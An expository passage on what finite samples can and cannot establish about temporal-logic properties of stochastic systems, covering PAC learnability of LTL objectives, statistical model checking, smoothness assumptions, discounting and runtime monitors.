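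Over T steps, the two robots' risks differ by less than qT. For q = 10⁻⁹ and T = 1,000, that bound is one in a million. The difference reaches one half only after about 700 million steps, or about two years at ten steps per second. Data can therefore support finite-time guarantees, but the bounds in those guarantees grow with T because they must include a risk per step that is too small to measure.

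### Bounds that finite runs do give

Samples can give a lower bound on the probability of some liveness properties, so the limits of sampling do not match the distinction between safety and liveness. Suppose 950 of 1,000 independent runs reach the door within 500 steps. These runs satisfy "eventually reach the door" whatever they do afterwards. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 99 per cent confident that the probability of reaching the door is at least 90.2 per cent. But the runs give no upper bound, since the other 50 might all arrive later. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. The probability of eventually tossing heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 otherwise, and no finite number of tails rules out the first case.

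The situation is reversed for safety. If 100 of 1,000 runs touch the stairs, the probability of "never touch the stairs" is at most 94.8 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. If no run touches them, the samples still give no lower bound on that probability over unbounded time, because the stairs might be the hidden trap. Sampling therefore cannot verify unbounded safety, just as it cannot verify recurrence.

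Samples of finite length give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of recurrence, such as visiting a charger infinitely often. A rare fall into a trap lowers this probability from one to zero, and a rare move onto a charger that the robot never leaves again raises it from zero to one. The same holds for persistence, because "stay in the lane from some time on" is the negation of "leave the lane infinitely often".

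| Property | Lower bound from finite runs? | Upper bound from finite runs? | Rare event that defeats the missing bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, F p | Yes | No | A late arrival |
| Safety, G p | No | Yes | A late accident |
| Reach-avoid | Yes | Yes | None, but undecided runs leave a gap |
| Recurrence, GF p | No | No | A trap, or an escape from one |
| Persistence, FG p | No | No | A trap, or an escape from one |

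Finite runs can give both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of satisfying a reach-avoid specification, because a run satisfies it by reaching the door safely and violates it by touching the stairs first. If 950 of 1,000 runs reach the door safely, 20 touch the stairs first and 30 do neither, the estimate lies between 95 and 98 per cent, before accounting for sampling error. Longer runs may narrow this gap, but it may never close if the system can get trapped in states from which it reaches neither the door nor the stairs.

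### Which formulas are learnable

Learning theorists have proved a related result about finding a policy in a Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities. An algorithm is PAC for a formula if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it uses must be bounded by a polynomial in only 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

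Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula exactly when the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the door within 500 steps" is finitary, but "reach the door" is not.

Their proof uses a pair of environments. In both, the robot waits in a state g and can take action 1 or action 2, either of which leaves it in g with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, action 1 leads to the goal and action 2 to a dead end in one environment, and the other way round in the other. Until the samples contain a move out of g, nothing distinguishes the two environments, and the algorithm can only guess. A PAC algorithm therefore needs at least

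N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and 1.6 billion if p = 10⁻⁹. Since the number of samples may not depend on p, no number is large enough.

The same pair of environments works for every other non-finitary formula, because each has runs whose outcome is still open after any number of steps. For example, a run that has visited the charger many times may never visit it again. Yang and colleagues label the states so that waiting in g produces the open part of such a run and leaving g settles the outcome. For finitary formulas, they add a record of progress to the state and give a reward if the run satisfies the formula. This creates a finite-horizon reward problem, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

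The theorem rules out learning a near-optimal policy for "reach the door", even though finite runs give a lower bound on a policy's probability of reaching it. A near-optimal policy must come close to the best alternative, so learning one also requires an upper bound on the alternatives' probability of reaching the door.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, and noted that their proof can be adapted to reachability. Their definition allows the number of samples to be any function of ε, δ and the sizes of the problem, so the result also rules out algorithms that need more than polynomially many samples.

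Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on their example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90 per cent chance of producing a near-optimal policy. Someone who does not know p cannot tell from these results when to stop training.

### Knowing the smallest transition probability

The most common remedy is to assume that every possible transition has probability at least p_min. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) showed that for a finite-state Markov chain, this one number is enough to estimate the probability of any LTL formula.

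The method looks for closed components, which are sets of states that the process can never leave and in which every state is reachable from every other. With probability one, a run of a finite chain eventually enters one and visits all its states infinitely often. In the product of the chain with a deterministic automaton, the component a run enters therefore determines whether the run satisfies the formula.

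Suppose a run has stayed within a set of states and taken at least k transitions from each of them. If the set had an exit, its probability would be at least p_min, and the run would have missed it with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k. For p_min = 0.01, k = 500 gives 99.3 per cent confidence that the set is closed. The simulation can then stop, and the method repeats such simulations to estimate how often runs end in an accepting component.

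A run may pass through several sets that look closed before it reaches one that is. Daca and colleagues therefore raise the required number of visits each time a new candidate appears, so that the error probabilities are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which sum to at most δ. For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the first candidate needs 528 visits to each state, and each later one needs about 69 more than the one before.

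The calculation does not use the number of states. In one benchmark with more than a quadrillion states and p_min = 0.5, the method took 31 seconds, while the competing methods timed out. The method also timed out on a chain of only 39 states that produces many false candidates.

The guarantee depends on this assumption. Excluding a trap with q = 10⁻⁹ requires a p_min no larger than 10⁻⁹, and 99 per cent confidence then takes 4.6 billion visits to each state. Continuous noise can push this number much higher. In the running example x' = 0.5x + w, dividing the line into cells gives a finite approximation. The chance of jumping from the centre straight out of the safe interval is 1.5 × 10⁻²³. If the approximation keeps this transition, the method needs about 3 × 10²³ visits to each state.

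*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extended reachability guarantees of this kind to systems in which one or two players choose actions. Its method requires knowing either p_min or the graph of possible transitions. Earlier methods with PAC guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe on systems with a few states, whereas this one often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

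Knowing the graph is a stronger assumption than knowing p_min. In a finite Markov chain, whether an LTL property holds with probability one depends only on which transitions are possible, so someone who knows the graph can determine this without samples and needs them only to estimate probabilities between zero and one.

Kueffner and colleagues point out that most published algorithms keep sampling until the result is precise enough but use the whole error budget again in each round, which invalidates their proofs. An interval that is correct 99 per cent of the time when the sample size is fixed in advance can be wrong far more often when the size is chosen after looking at the data. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, whose intervals are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long sampling continues. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples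 than the previous state of the art.

### Knowing how long the system takes to settle

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead assume a time scale, the ε-recurrence time T. For a Markov chain, T is the smallest number of steps in which a run visits every state of some closed component twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For a decision process, T is the largest such value over all policies that choose their action from the current state alone.

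Given T, their algorithm learns a policy for any ω-regular property from a number of samples that is polynomial in T and the usual quantities. It assumes that any action tried fewer than k times in a given state leads immediately to success, so the best policy in this optimistic model keeps trying unfamiliar actions. After k tries, the algorithm uses the observed transition frequencies instead. It stops when the current policy can take only well-sampled actions within T steps, and with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy is within 6ε of optimal.

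In the grid example, a robot must visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. With 12 states, 4 actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee, with 90 per cent confidence, a policy within 30 percentage points of the best. The computation took about 40 minutes. Every policy it produced was optimal, so far fewer tries would probably be enough.

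A hidden trap makes T large. For q = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.05, the charger robot needs about 3 billion steps before it has fallen with probability 95 per cent. Anyone who supplies T = 19 has therefore ruled out such a trap. p_min and the number of states also give a bound on T, but it is very loose. For the grid, with p_min = 0.2, this bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

Recent work has refined these parameters for particular properties. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) uses a simulator to give near-optimal sample bounds for recurrence under a constraint, and leaves general ω-regular properties to future work. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) bounds the number of samples for two-player games in terms of the "expected conditional distance", roughly the average number of steps to the target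 on runs that reach it.

### Does smoothness exclude the trap?

Wu and colleagues say that strong guarantees over longer horizons are generally infeasible without prior knowledge such as a Lipschitz constant. Even knowing a Lipschitz constant is not enough for unbounded safety.

To see this, extend the running example so that it has a second resting point at x = 4:

- f(x) = 0.5x for x ≤ 1,
- f(x) = 1.5x − 1 for x between 1 and 3,
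- f(x) = 0.5x + 2 for x ≥ 3.

Let x' = f(x) + w, where w is Gaussian noise truncated so that |w| ≤ 0.5. From x0 = 0.5, the state stays between −1 and 1 forever and returns to |x| ≤ 0.2 infinitely often. In a modified system, the next state is 4 with probability q at each step, regardless of the current state. After the first such jump, the state stays between 3 and 5 forever.

Both systems have the same Lipschitz constant. For any fixed value of the disturbance, two nearby states move apart by a factor of at most 1.5, and the jump to 4 sends both to the same point. Yet "always between −1 and 1" and "return to |x| ≤ 0.2 infinitely often" have probability one in the original system and zero in the modified one. A Lipschitz bound cannot rule out the trap, because it only limits how much the behaviour changes between neighbouring states, and the trap is a rare event that can occur at every state.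 Kernel methods with a positive error radius cannot rule it out either, because a small enough q changes the expected values by less than the radius.

Without noise there are no rare events, so a Lipschitz constant can be enough, as it is for the neural closure certificates of Nadali and colleagues.

Smoothness does help with recurrence if we also know a region that the system never leaves. Suppose we know that the state stays between −1 and 1, and we can start the system anywhere in this interval. Any trap would then lie inside the interval, where V(x) = x² could not keep falling on average. We would see this failure to fall in samples from nearby states.

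Outside the target, the expected fall in V is at least 0.02. Suppose we know that, per unit of x, the expected next value of V changes by at most 0.5 and V by at most 2. A grid with a spacing of 0.004 has about 400 points outside the target and adds an error of at most 0.005. With about 212,000 transitions sampled from each point, the sampling error is also below 0.005 at all points at once, with 99 per cent confidence. About 85 million transitions are therefore enough to prove recurrence with probability one, at that confidence.

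Samples cannot establish the premise, that the state never leaves the interval, because it is itself an unbounded safety property.

Persistence cannot be verified from samples even when the target region is known. Suppose a system settles in |x| ≤ 0.2 and stays there. Adding a probability q per step of jumping to 0.5 would be just as hard to detect as the trap, but it would make the state leave the target region infinitely often.

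### Discounts and deadlines

Another response is to weaken the specification. Alur and colleagues attribute the appeal of discounted rewards to their robustness, meaning that a policy that is optimal for a slightly inaccurate model is nearly optimal for the true system. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 at every step collects a discounted total of 100, and a trap with q = 10⁻⁹ lowers this by about one part in ten million. Safety specifications lack this robustness. In one example from Alur and colleagues, an arbitrarily small error in the model leads to a policy that violates the specification with probability one, although another policy never violates it.

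The disadvantage of discounting is that the score depends very little on the distant future. Suppose a run that first becomes unsafe at step t loses 0.99^t from a perfect score of 1. An accident at step 1,000 then lowers the score by only 0.00004. A robot that is certain to have an accident eventually, but only after a billion steps on average, scores 0.9999999. Littman and colleagues proposed a discounted variant of LTL in 2017. Perez and colleagues object that such variants differ significantly in meaning from LTL.

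Several learning algorithms keep the LTL formula as the goal and use discounted rewards as an approximation. The best policy for the rewards is also the best for the formula if the discount factor is close enough to 1. But how close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so any factor chosen in advance is too low if q is small enough.

Deadlines keep the ordinary meaning of the specification and make the limits of the data explicit. If the risk of a fall is the same at every step, a million transitions without a fall show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk per step is at most 3 in a million. The risk over 1,000 steps is then at most 0.3 per cent, but the same data give no useful bound for ten million steps.

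### Watching a single run

The monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues tests a certificate, whereas the standard runtime monitor for LTL checks the current run against the formula. The standard monitor returns "true" if every continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For GF p it always returns "inconclusive". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which 43 of 97 common formulas always gave "inconclusive".

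Fischer's monitor always outputs "true" or "false", with a level of confidence. It assumes that the system is an unknown finite Markov chain and that p_min is known. From the run so far, it builds the most likely model, which contains only the states and transitions that have occurred. In this model, the run will satisfy the formula with probability either 0 or 1, which determines the verdict. The confidence is a lower bound on how many times more likely the observations are under this model than under any model with the opposite verdict.

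For example, suppose the charger robot has circled a loop of states, leaving each at least 500 times, and the monitor's verdict on "return to the charger infinitely often" is "true". A rival model must include an exit from the loop that the robot has not yet taken, with probability at least p_min. If p_min = 0.01, the observations are at least 150 times less likely under such a model than under one without the exit. Without p_min, the exit could be so rare that both models fit the run almost equally well, and the confidence would never rise. Fischer proves that, given p_min, the verdict is eventually correct and the confidence then grows without limit. Until then, the verdict may change.

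If the dynamics and the noise distribution are known, observations can instead be used to update a barrier bound. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (Feng, An and Xu, 2025) considers a system whose state is observed to lie in certain sets at certain times. One function gives an upper bound a on the probability that the system matches these observations and later becomes unsafe. Another gives a lower bound b on the probability of the observations themselves. Given the observations, the system stays safe with probability at least 1 − a/b. For example, this bound is 99 per cent if a is 0.001 and b is 0.1, but zero if the observations are so unusual that b is also 0.001.

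For reach-avoid, Feng and colleagues bound the probability that the system enters the unsafe set before the target, then subtract that bound from 1 to bound the probability of success. They assume that the system enters one of the two sets with probability one, which the subtraction requires. If the system could get stuck in an undetected region outside both sets, the subtraction would count those runs as successes.
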